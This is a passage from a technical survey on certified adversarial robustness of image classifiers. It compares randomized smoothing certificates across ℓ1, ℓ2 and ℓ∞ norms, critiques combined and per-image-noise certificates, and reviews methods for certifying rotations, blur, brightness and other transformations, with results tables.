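On CIFAR-10, where √d is 55.4, Jiang and colleagues' larger budgets require R = 1.74, a value set by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 alone. Their smaller budgets require only R = 0.5, set by the ℓ1 budget of 0.5, and this R gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255.

Certifying a large radius requires a lot of noise. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993 at a 0.1% failure rate, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ. A radius of 1.74 requires σ of at least 0.46, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 budget of 12 that is common in adversarial training would require σ of at least 3.1, which would hide the image.

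*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists published ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues' original method certifies 43% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 9% at 1.75. The best later methods that use the same noise for every image reach 66% and 25% at these radii.

### Noise shaped to the norm

Uniform noise suits ℓ1 better. Suppose each pixel receives an independent random value between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube, and the noisy copies of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. Where the cubes overlap, both images produce the same copies equally often, so only the part outside the overlap can change the vote. Pixel i contributes at most |δ_i|/2λ to that part, which makes it at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ in total. The label therefore stays the same as long as

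‖δ‖₁ < 2λ·(p_A − 1/2).

At equal standard deviation σ, uniform noise gives a larger ℓ1 radius than Gaussian noise when p_A is below about 0.93. At p_A = 0.6, the radius is 0.35σ for uniform noise and 0.25σ for Gaussian noise. At p_A = 0.99, it is 1.70σ for uniform noise and 2.33σ for Gaussian noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, explain which shape of noise suits which norm. If the noise is uniform over a solid, the volume that a small shift moves outside the solid's old position is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow that the solid casts in that direction. An ℓ1 attacker can make the longest shift, in Euclidean distance, along a single pixel axis, and a cube casts a small shadow along its axes. Yang and colleagues prove that the best solid of a given volume is a cube against ℓ1 and a ball against ℓ2. Against ℓ∞ it is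 a polytope that is hard to sample from, but a ball comes close to it in high dimension. The optimality result for general noise covers only images whose p_A is barely above one half, but their experiments are consistent with it. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, uniform noise certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images and 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 39% and 40% for Laplace noise, the previous best method.

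Uniform noise gives weak certificates for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that uniform noise between −b and b cannot certify an ℓ2 radius of 2b/√d or an ℓ∞ radius of 2b/d for all base classifiers, however high p_A is. For CIFAR-10 with b = 1, these limits are 0.036 and 0.00065, and the second is a sixth of one brightness step.

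### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

A base classifier can add up all d pixel values and compare the sum with a threshold. Independent noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d, but an attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd. So an ε of the order of σ/√d is enough to change the vote, whatever the distribution of the noise.

Kumar and colleagues prove this for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric, and continuous. With two labels, the largest ℓ∞ radius that such noise can certify for every base classifier with a given p_A is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)). At p_A = 0.9, this bound is only 1.75 times the Gaussian radius.

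Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They ask for a radius ε that holds for every base classifier whose two most likely labels differ in probability by more than t. The noise and a shifted copy of it must then be almost indistinguishable, for every shift in the ℓp ball. For p above 2, the ball contains at least d/2 perpendicular shifts that are very long in ℓ2, and the noise has to be wide in all of these directions. The average squared noise per pixel must be at least

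(ε²·d^(1−2/p)/800)·(1 − t)/t².

For ℓ∞, the lower bound on the noise variance grows in proportion to d. With ε = 8/255 and t = 0.5, the standard deviation must be at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise would need 2.6 and 18, about 30 times as much, so the theorem shows how the noise must grow with d, but its bound on the amount is far from tight.

Yang and colleagues let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from image to image. They assume that the certificate uses only the probability of a label under noise, and that for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. If the margin the certificate requires is small enough compared with how well the images can be told apart, the certified ℓp radius for images of dimension d is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)). For ℓ∞, this limit is of order 1/√d,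 which Gaussian noise already reaches. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, it is a constant, so larger images do not allow larger radii. The proof is for two labels, but the limit also applies to current certificates for many labels, because they bound each label's probability separately.

All three theorems concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier. A particular smoothed network may be far more robust, but proving this requires more information about the network than p_A.

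### Combining Gaussian and uniform certificates

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* uses an extra rule to merge its Gaussian and uniform classifiers, which are both built on the same network.

| Outcome for the image | Label returned | ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers return the same label | That label | The larger of the two, for each norm |
| Only one classifier abstains | The other's label | The other's radii |
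| Both abstain, or the labels differ | None | 0 |

Nandi and colleagues train with the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise, which has thinner tails than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. When they tested with Gaussian noise of σ = 1.0, this training gave an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.592, counting misclassified images as 0. Training with Gaussian noise of the same total size as the sum gave 0.477, and training with Gaussian noise of σ = 1.0 gave 0.492.

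A regularizer reduces the effect of the mismatch between training noise and test noise. The network processes each image three times, with combined noise, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The regularizer then adds two KL divergences to the loss, one between the outputs under combined and Gaussian noise and one between the outputs under combined and uniform noise. This raised the ℓ2 average from 0.592 to 0.769 and lowered clean accuracy from 45.7% to 44.5%.

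Nandi and colleagues compare methods at equal clean accuracy, since more noise usually raises the radius and lowers accuracy. The strongest baseline is Gaussian smoothing with consistency regularization, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image. Its average ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are equal because both radii are R. These are the CIFAR-10 results from the published version.

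| Clean accuracy, about | Baseline, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Combined, ℓ1 | Combined, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| 60% | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| 71% | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| 74% | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

The gain is 3 to 8% for ℓ1 and almost zero for ℓ2, where the combined method is slightly worse at 71% clean accuracy. A network specialized for ℓ1, trained and tested with uniform noise of σ = 1.0, does much better on that norm, with an average ℓ1 radius of 0.967 at 75.2% clean accuracy, compared with 0.577 at 74.5% for the combined method. The specialized network would probably fail under Gaussian noise, since one trained on uniform noise of only σ = 0.5 classified 14.8% of images correctly with Gaussian smoothing. The trade-off between perturbation types therefore appears here too, as a conflict between two kinds of noise.

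### Which classifier the combined certificate covers

The larger of the two radii is a valid guarantee for one of the two smoothed classifiers, but the paper does not prove that the radii hold for the deployed classifier, which is the combined rule.

Suppose both classifiers label an image "cat". The Gaussian one has a radius of 0.5 for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the uniform one has an ℓ1 radius of 0.8, which implies an ℓ2 radius of 0.8/55.4 = 0.014. The rule reports 0.8 for ℓ1 and 0.5 for ℓ2. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.7, the uniform classifier still returns "cat", but the Gaussian one may return "dog", and then the rule returns no label. The rule can also return no label after an ℓ2 change of 0.3, because the uniform classifier may change its label. The rule is guaranteed to return "cat" only where both classifiers are, up to 0.5 for ℓ1 and 0.014 for ℓ2.

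The rule can even return the wrong label. Near the edge of the uniform classifier's certified radius, its probability for "cat" may be only just above one half. If it is below about 50.5%, a test with 100,000 samples usually abstains, and the rule then returns the Gaussian classifier's label, "dog".

A stricter rule would return a label only if both classifiers return it with confidence. Inside the larger radius, at least one classifier still favours "cat", so apart from sampling errors an attacker can force an abstention but not a wrong label. This guarantee covers the union, but it is weaker than a certificate, which requires the label to stay the same. The rule would also lower clean accuracy somewhat, because it abstains whenever either classifier does. In one comparison, adding the uniform classifier raised clean accuracy from 59.3% to 60.3%, and the gain came from images on which the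 Gaussian classifier abstained.

If the label must stay the same, the Gaussian classifier alone is the better choice. In that comparison, its average radius was 0.742 for both norms. Kumar and colleagues' limit for the uniform noise used means that the combined rule's provable ℓ2 radius could not exceed 0.04 on any image.

### Failure probability and sampling cost

If two certificates from separate samples are each wrong with probability at most 0.1%, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%, whether or not the samples are independent. For k certificates, the chance is at most k × 0.1%. Running each of two tests at 0.05% keeps the total at or below 0.1% and lowers the largest possible Gaussian radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Converting one Gaussian certificate to three norms adds no failure probability, because all three radii are correct whenever the one estimate is.

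The main drawback is computation time. Hong and colleagues measured 27 seconds per ImageNet image for ordinary Gaussian smoothing with 100,000 samples on four V100 GPUs. A second noise distribution doubles that time. Using fewer samples shrinks the certified radius, which is at most 3.20σ with 10,000 samples.

Levine and Feizi certify ℓ1 robustness without random sampling. Their method divides the range of each pixel into bins of width Λ with a random offset, and the network receives only the bin of each pixel. Two values that differ by δ_i land in different bins with probability at most δ_i/Λ. These probabilities add up to at most ‖δ‖₁/Λ even if the offsets of different pixels are dependent, so one random number can set all the offsets. Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so for Λ = 1 there are only 255 cases, and running the network on each gives an exact certificate. The certificate applies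 to the binned classifier, however, so adding a Gaussian ℓ2 certificate would again involve two classifiers.

### More information from the same noisy copies

Another approach keeps one smoothed classifier and uses the noisy copies to estimate the gradient of p_A as well as p_A itself. An ℓ∞ attacker of size ε can lower p_A by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of this gradient. The R/√d radius assumes the worst case, a gradient spread evenly over all the pixels. If the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels, its ℓ1 norm is much smaller and a larger ℓ∞ radius may be provable.

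The gradient's ℓ1 norm is hard to estimate by sampling. At p_A = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, its worst-case value is about 9.7/σ. With 100,000 noisy copies, summing the absolute values of the 3,072 estimated gradient entries would give about 7.4/σ even if the true gradient were zero, because of sampling error. A useful estimate would need many more copies or a better method.

An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the noisy versions of x and x + δ have a small divergence, no base classifier can treat them very differently. This reasoning works for any norm for which one can bound the divergence, and Dvijotham and colleagues built a certification framework on it in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues, the framework's radii are too loose in practice for non-Gaussian noise when it uses only p_A. A "full-information" version, which also uses many moments of the base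 classifier's output, gives larger radii but is about 100 times slower.

### Noise scaled pixel by pixel

Hong and colleagues' method, UCAN, gives each pixel its own noise level σ_i and its own offset μ_i. Dividing each pixel by its σ_i turns the noise back into ordinary noise, so any existing certificate with radius R for any ℓp norm becomes

‖(δ₁/σ₁, …, δ_d/σ_d)‖_p ≤ R.

This region extends further along pixels with more noise. The largest ordinary ℓp ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σ_i. The conversion works for Gaussian, uniform, Laplace and other noise, which is why it is called universal.

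Hong and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods when a small network chooses the σ_i and μ_i separately for each image. The accuracy is 70% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, 70% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 77% with Gaussian noise or 82% with uniform noise at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0. The ℓ∞ result is not separate evidence, because it comes from dividing the ℓ2 certificate by √d. Generating the noise settings adds only about a third of a second per ImageNet image.

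These certificates do not cover a classifier that anyone could deploy on attacked images. The proof computes the noise settings from the clean image x and assumes that x + δ is classified with the same settings. A deployed classifier receives only x + δ and would compute new ones. Hong and colleagues defend their approach by saying that the guarantee is tied to the clean input. An ordinary certificate is too, but it applies to one fixed function that gives the same label at x and x + δ.

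In an extreme case, the offset μ could draw a bright marker in a corner of the image to encode the label chosen by an ordinary, easily attacked classifier, and the base network could read only that marker. If the marker stays fixed, almost every noisy copy gets the same label, so the certified radius is close to its maximum. In use, however, an attacker who changes the ordinary classifier's label also changes the marker, which makes the final answer wrong. There is no evidence that UCAN's networks learn such a code, but their training favours offsets that make the right label easier to recognise, and Hong and colleagues observe that the offsets are large.

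Earlier methods with image-dependent noise, such as ANCER, store the noise settings of certified images and reuse them for nearby inputs. Hong and colleagues present removing this memory as an advantage, but the guarantee does not extend to attacked inputs without it or some substitute.

UCAN's other two versions avoid this problem by fixing the noise in advance, using either a pattern with less noise in the centre or a map learned for the whole dataset. Their gains in ordinary ℓp radius were small, and the fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For Gaussian noise, the gains are small because noise with levels σ_i equals noise at the smallest level on every pixel plus some extra noise, which can be counted as part of the base classifier. The resulting ℓp certificate is then an ordinary Gaussian certificate at the smallest level. Fixed uneven noise helps only if the attacker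 may change some pixels more than others.

### Comparison with deterministic training

Gaussian certificates can be compared directly with those of the deterministic networks from the previous section, because the formula at the start of this section gives the ℓ2 radius that covers each of Jiang and colleagues' unions. The table shows, in percent, the best fixed-noise smoothing result in Hong and colleagues' lists next to CURE's best union certified accuracy.

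| Dataset and budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ2 radius needed | Smoothing | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.50 | 66 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) | 1.74 | 25 | 29.3 |
| MNIST (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.80 | at most 40 | 97.5 |

The second smoothing figure is for a radius of 1.75. The MNIST figure is for 2.25, the largest radius listed, and accuracy can only fall at larger radii. Hong and colleagues' MNIST list contains at least one error, since its row for Cohen and colleagues is identical to the CIFAR-10 row, but the gap on MNIST is too large for such an error to matter.

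Smoothing does better than CURE when the ℓ∞ budget is small and worse when it is large. The CIFAR-10 differences are only about five points, and the networks also differ, usually with 110 layers for smoothing and seven for CURE. The best smoothing method at the smaller budgets also removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, and without this step the best figure is 63%.

On ImageNet, √d is 388, so even an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. The best fixed-noise method in the list certifies 40% of images at a radius of 1.5. A budget of 4/255 would need a radius of 6.1, but the list ends at 3.5, where the best figure is 19%.

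## Certifying combined image transformations, with and without pixel noise

A rotation, a blur or a change of brightness usually alters an image too much for the ℓp certificates of the previous sections, but one or two numbers describe each transformation. Certificates for these transformations therefore cover a range of parameters, such as all angles up to 10 degrees, instead of a ball of pixel changes. The same approach works for compositions, with the parameters of all the transformations certified jointly. Some methods compute bounds on every pixel, and others apply random transformations and take a vote over the classifier's predictions. Both can also cover a small amount of pixel noise on top of the transformation.

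### Why small balls miss rotations

Rotating an image by an angle θ (in radians) moves a pixel at distance s from the centre by about s·θ. In a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, a 4-degree rotation moves a pixel that is 15 places from the centre by about one place. If an edge between black and white runs through that spot, the pixel value changes by 1, which is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If 25 such pixels change in all three colours, the ℓ2 size of the change is √75 = 8.7, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

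Still, the rotated versions of an image form only a curve in the space of images, because the angle determines all 3,072 values. One can divide the range of angles into short intervals and enclose each piece of the curve in its own small region, instead of enclosing the whole curve in one large ball. If the label stays the same on every region, it stays the same over the whole range of angles.

### One box of parameters in a fixed order

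A composition turns the curve into a surface with one dimension per parameter. Suppose an attacker scales an image by λ, rotates it by φ and shears it (slants it sideways) by γ. The attacker's choices form a box of triples (λ, φ, γ), and the certificate must hold for all of them. The verifier in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) combines the three steps into one map on coordinates. For each pixel of the new image, the inverse of this map gives the point in the original that its value comes from. That point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the new value is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels (bilinear interpolation).

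Such a certificate covers only one order of the transformations, and shearing before rotating gives a different image from rotating before shearing. For some pairs, a certificate for one order also covers the other if its parameter range is wide enough. For example, multiplying every pixel value by 1 + c and then adding b is the same as adding b/(1 + c) first and then multiplying. To cover contrast changes of up to 40% followed by brightness shifts of up to 0.4, a brightness-first certificate must allow shifts of up to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Where no such conversion exists, each order needs its own certificate, so three transformations can require up to six.

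The certificate also assumes a single interpolation. An attacker who rotates an image, saves it and then scales the saved file interpolates twice. The result differs slightly from every image in the certified set.

### Linear bounds on every pixel

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented DeepG, a verifier that handles any composition of geometric transformations. For every pixel, DeepG finds two linear functions of the parameters that bound the pixel's value from below and above throughout the box. It first fits these functions to the pixel's values at sampled parameters. Because the true value may cross a function between samples, DeepG then bounds the largest possible violation by optimisation and shifts the function by that amount. A NeurIPS (2019) review of the paper described DeepG as apparently the first verifier that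 could handle non-trivial combinations of rotations, translations, scaling and shear.

Linear functions capture how pixels vary together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.5 + t and 0.4 + t for a parameter t between 0 and 0.2, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first. The true result is always 0.1, and linear bounds give exactly 0.1 because t cancels. Separate intervals for the two pixels, [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6], allow results from −0.1 to 0.3. Splitting the range of t into four equal parts narrows the interval result to between 0.05 and 0.15 in each part.

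### Intervals fast enough for training

Plain intervals can therefore replace linear bounds if the boxes are small enough, and Yang and colleagues use intervals in their verifier. They found that existing geometric verifiers spend most of their time bounding the transformed images, before the network is involved. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on its content, so their verifier computes the weights once per box and reuses them for every image. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and the verifier stores only the others, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels in parallel.

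They illustrate the calculation with a 3 × 3 image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. The new top-left pixel is a weighted sum of the old one (0.55), with a weight between 0.96 and 1, two neighbours (0.50 and 0.53), with weights of up to 0.02 each, and the centre (0.49), with a weight of up to 0.0004. Its value therefore lies between 0.53 and 0.57. This interval is too wide, because the true weights add up to at most 1 while their upper bounds add up to 1.04. Smaller boxes reduce the excess. Ordinary IBP then carries the intervals through the network.

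Because the verifier is so fast, Yang and colleagues could use it in training. Their method, certified geometric training (CGT), picks random parameters θ from the allowed range at each step and combines two losses:

κ · (ordinary loss on the image transformed by θ) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss on the small box from θ − ν to θ + ν).

During training, κ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the box grows to its full size. Over many steps, the random boxes cover the whole range. SABR also trains on a small box, but places it near the worst point an attack finds. Networks trained with existing methods for ℓ∞ balls did worse under the same verifier.

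### What the deterministic methods certified

The table compares CGT with the earlier approach of training a network on attacked and randomly transformed images and certifying it with DeepG. Because DeepG is slow, Yang and colleagues ran it on only 100 images per setting, but they ran their own verifier on all 10,000. The box counts are calculated from the box sizes they report (for CIFAR-10, partly from the pixel intervals). Accuracies are in percent.

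| Dataset and ranges | Boxes | CGT, unmodified | CGT, certified | Seconds per image | DeepG, certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 240 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 0.00045 | 86 | 19 |
| MNIST: translation 2 pixels in each direction | 6,400 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 0.0090 | 77 | 368 |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 3,200 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 0.0048 | 34 | 155 |
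| MNIST: shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 16,384 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 0.024 | 72 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 10° | 100,000 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 0.465 | 65 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shear 2% | 64,000 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 0.263 | 39 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 640,000 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 2.725 | 43 | 163 |

On the same 100 images that DeepG checked, CGT certified 65% for the CIFAR-10 rotation and 49% for the four-way composition.

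The composition rows use much smaller ranges than the single-rotation rows, so comparing the rows understates how much composing transformations lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a rotation of up to 10 degrees leaves 63.2% of images certified, but a rotation of 1 degree with tiny changes of scale, contrast and brightness leaves only 42.3%. Much of this drop probably comes from looser bounds. Even with 640,000 boxes, the average pixel interval for the four-way composition was 0.0064 wide, about 120 times wider than for the rotation alone. CGT also trained on wider intervals for the composition, which would help explain the lower accuracy on unmodified images.

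Certification time is almost proportional to the number of boxes, at about 1.5 microseconds per box on MNIST and 4 to 5 on CIFAR-10. Each parameter therefore multiplies the certification time. If the five-parameter MNIST composition allowed rotations of 30 degrees instead of 2, with boxes of the same size, it would need 15 times as many boxes.

For larger images, Yang and colleagues reported only single transformations. On Tiny ImageNet, a wide residual network had a certified accuracy of 25.7% for a shear of 2%, 21.3% for a scaling of 2% and 17.4% for a rotation of 5 degrees. They also certified a network that predicts steering angles from road images. For camera rotations of up to 2 degrees, CGT narrowed the verifier's range of possible predictions from 180 degrees to 5.4 degrees.

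### Adding ℓ∞ noise to the box

Suppose the attacker also adds ℓ∞ noise of size up to ε after the transformation. If a pixel lies between l and u for all parameters in a box, it lies between l − ε and u + ε after the noise. The verifier widens every interval this way and runs IBP as before. If all boxes pass, the certificate covers every combination of allowed parameters and noise. DeepG's linear bounds can be widened by ε in the same way.

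The noise may also come first, for example from a camera whose image software later rotates. Suppose the new pixel takes its value from a point that lies a fraction a of the way between two columns of pixels and a fraction b of the way between two rows. The interpolation weights are

(1 − a)(1 − b), a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and ab.

None of them is negative, and they add up to 1. Near the border, some of the four positions lie outside the image and count as 0, so the remaining weights add up to less than 1. The noise in the new pixel is w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃ + w₄δ₄, where no δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Its absolute value is therefore at most

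(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)·ε ≤ ε.

The same widened intervals cover noise added before or after the rotation, and the argument also holds for translation, scaling and shear. If noise of size ε is added both before and after, the intervals must be widened by 2ε. Increasing the contrast by 5% afterwards enlarges noise of size ε to 1.05ε, but clipping pixel values to [0, 1] never enlarges it.

Yang and colleagues did not test this combination. Their networks would probably need retraining, because noise of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 would widen every interval by 0.016, about 300 times the average width for the rotation alone. However, the parameter boxes could then be 50 times as large, which would add only about 0.003 to the width and reduce the number of boxes for the 10-degree rotation from 100,000 to 2,000.

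### Voting over random transformations

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the transformation's parameters. The smoothed classifier classifies many randomly transformed copies of its input and returns the most frequent label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the Gaussian certificate carries over if the transformations add up, meaning that transforming by α and then by β is the same as transforming by α + β. The radius is again σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), but it is in the units of the parameters, such as pixels for translation. The noise has only as many dimensions as there are parameters, so the dimension limits from the previous section matter much less.

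In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) extend this to a larger class of transformations. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, with any two parameters, equals applying it once with a third parameter that depends smoothly and reversibly on the second.

Gaussian blur is the simplest case, because the squared radii of successive blurs add up. A blur cannot have a negative radius, so Li and colleagues use exponential noise with rate λ instead of Gaussian noise. If an attacker blurs the image by α, the total blur always exceeds α. A share 1 − e^(−λα) of the original random blurs was smaller than α and can no longer occur. In the worst case, all of these had voted for the top label, so the share of other votes grows from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A)·e^(λα). The label stays the same as long as this is below one half, or

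α < −ln(2(1 − p_A))/λ.

With an average random blur of 10, certifying robustness to a blur of 36 requires p_A above 98.6%. On all three datasets, exponential noise gave a larger average certified radius than uniform or half-Gaussian noise of the same variance.

### Four transformations in one certificate

Brightness followed by contrast is resolvable, but its parameters don't simply add up. If the attacker shifts the brightness by b₁ and multiplies the result by e^(k₁), and the classifier then applies its own random b₂ and k₂, the pixel value v becomes

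e^(k₁+k₂)·(v + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂).

The attacker has shifted the contrast noise by k₁ and the brightness noise by b₁, and has also changed the width of the brightness noise by a factor of e^(−k₁). Li and colleagues account for the new width by replacing p_A with a lower value p̃, the smallest probability that the top label could have under brightness noise of that width. The prediction is then safe if

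√(k²/σ² + b²/(e^(−k)·τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃),

where σ and τ are the noise levels for contrast and brightness.

With σ = τ = 0.4, certifying a brightness shift of 0.4 requires 84.1% of the votes for the top label, and certifying a 40% contrast increase requires 85.6%. Certifying the brightness shift followed by the contrast increase requires 96.3%. An image whose top label has 90% of the votes can therefore be certified against each change alone but not against their composition.

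Adding translation and blur keeps the composition resolvable because both commute with the other steps. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so adjusting brightness and contrast before or after blurring gives the same result. Translation commutes when borders are reflected. Applying the whole chain twice is therefore equivalent to applying it once with combined parameters. Translations and squared blur radii add up, and brightness and contrast merge as above.

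The noise is exponential for blur and Gaussian for the rest. For a translation of length T and a squared blur radius B, the certificate holds if

(1 − p̃)·e^(λB) < 1 − Φ(S), with S = √(k²/σ² + b²/(e^(−k)·τ)² + T²/σ_T²).

If 99% of the votes (after the correction for contrast) go to the top label, S can be as large as 2.33 without blur. An attack whose blur equals the average random blur multiplies the remaining 1% by e (about 2.72), which lowers the limit on S to 1.92.

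The certificates have one gap for real image files, which cannot store pixel values below 0 or above 1. Brightening a pixel from 0.9 by 0.3 stores 1.0, and darkening it by the same amount then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the combined effect is no longer the sum of the two changes. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast without this cut-off, while Yang and colleagues' verifier includes it. At shifts of 40%, many pixels of an ordinary photograph would reach the limit.

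The table gives Li and colleagues' certified accuracies as percentages of 500 test images. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 range | Certified | ImageNet range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (squared radius) | 16 | 63.6 | 36 | 51.6 |
| Translation | 20 pixels | 80.8 | 100 pixels | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 40% | 87.0 | 40% | 70.0 |
| Contrast and brightness | 40% each | 82.4 | 40% each | 61.4 |
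| All four | blur 1, 5 pixels, 10% each | 58.2 | blur 10, 10 pixels, 20% each | 32.8 |

Contrast alone, which had the lower certified accuracy of the two transformations, reached 63.6% on ImageNet with the same noise levels as in the example above, so adding brightness lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Composing all four transformations lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points relative to the worst single transformation, even though every range is at least halved. Part of the loss comes from looseness in the certificate, since accuracy was still 47.4% under the strongest attacks Li and colleagues tried.

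### Rotation and scaling

Rotation is not resolvable because of interpolation. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different image from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore don't use random rotations for the vote. They add Gaussian noise to the pixels, as in ordinary smoothing, and cover the curve of rotated images with ℓ2 balls in three steps:

1. Rotate the image by N angles spread evenly over the range, and compute the certified ℓ2 radius at each of the rotated images. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
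2. Compute a bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N samples. This distance is the interpolation error.
3. If all N samples have the same label as the original and M < R, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball, and the label holds for the whole range.

The second step is the hard one, since M must hold for infinitely many angles. Between each pair of neighbouring samples, Li and colleagues measure the squared distance at n further angles. They also derive a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, from the colours that each pixel passes over as the image turns. Between two measurements a gap h apart, the squared distance can exceed their average by at most L·h/2, which gives a valid bound for all angles in between. The extra measurements take little compute because they require no votes. On CIFAR-10, with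 N = 556 and n = 200, computing the bound took less than two seconds per image on ten processes. Without the extra measurements, the same precision would have required votes at about 111,000 angles. M doesn't depend on the network, so one can compute it once and reuse it.

Pixels that move into or out of the frame would make the colours jump, so for rotations the method blackens everything outside the largest centred circle. For scaling, it enumerates the jumps, which number at most the image's height plus its width.

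### Adding brightness and ℓ2 noise to a rotation

Suppose the attacker rotates the image by α, which gives φ(x, α), and then adds noise δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most r. Let α_i be the sampled angle whose image is nearest to φ(x, α). By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(x, α) + δ − φ(x, α_i)‖₂ ≤ ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂ ≤ M + r.

The attacked image therefore lies inside a certified ball whenever R > M + r, so the noise increases the required radius by only r. For example, with σ = 0.5 and M = 0.3, the top label needs 72.6% of the votes at every sampled angle without noise, and 75.8% with noise of r = 0.05.

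Treating a brightness change in the same way would be hopeless, because a shift of 0.2 on every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 11. Li and colleagues instead add a random brightness shift of standard deviation σ_b to each noisy copy. For shifts of up to b₀, the condition becomes

R > √((M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)²).

If σ_b is also 0.5, a shift of 0.2 raises the required R in the example from 0.35 to 0.40 and the required share of votes to 79.0%.

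This certificate covers ℓ2 noise that the attacker adds after the rotation or scaling. Noise added before an enlargement can grow in ℓ2 norm, so covering it would require a larger r. For example, enlarging an image by 30% spreads a smooth patch of noise over 1.69 times as many pixels, which raises its ℓ2 norm by a factor of about 1.3.

The next table shows certified accuracy as Li and colleagues add brightness and then ℓ2 noise of 0.05 to the same geometric change.

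| Dataset, geometric range, brightness range | Geometric change alone | With brightness | With brightness and ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 50°, 20% | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10°, 10% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30°, 20% | 63.6 | 61.4 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 30%, 30% | 58.8 | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, rotation 30°, 20% | 30.4 | 26.8 | 26.6 |
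| ImageNet, scaling 30%, 30% | 26.4 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Adding brightness changes lowers certified accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 points. Adding ℓ2 noise lowers it by up to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, even though the noise budget is only 0.05, a tenth of the usual 0.5. That budget allows a change of about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale to one pixel value, or less than a quarter of a step to all 3,072 values. The method could cover ℓ∞ noise by bounding its ℓ2 norm, but even 2/255 on CIFAR-10 would require r = 0.43, so the deterministic route is better suited to ℓ∞ noise.

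Combining transformations lowers accuracy more for networks without a defence. Under the strongest attacks Li and colleagues tried, an ordinary ImageNet network had an accuracy of 37.0% for rotations of up to 30 degrees, 21.2% when brightness changes were added, and 14.0% when ℓ2 noise was added as well. Their smoothed networks had 37.8%, 36.8% and 36.4%. However, smoothed networks are less accurate on unmodified images. The one tested on rotations alone had an accuracy of 46.2% on these images, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network.

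### Guarantees for the image a user receives

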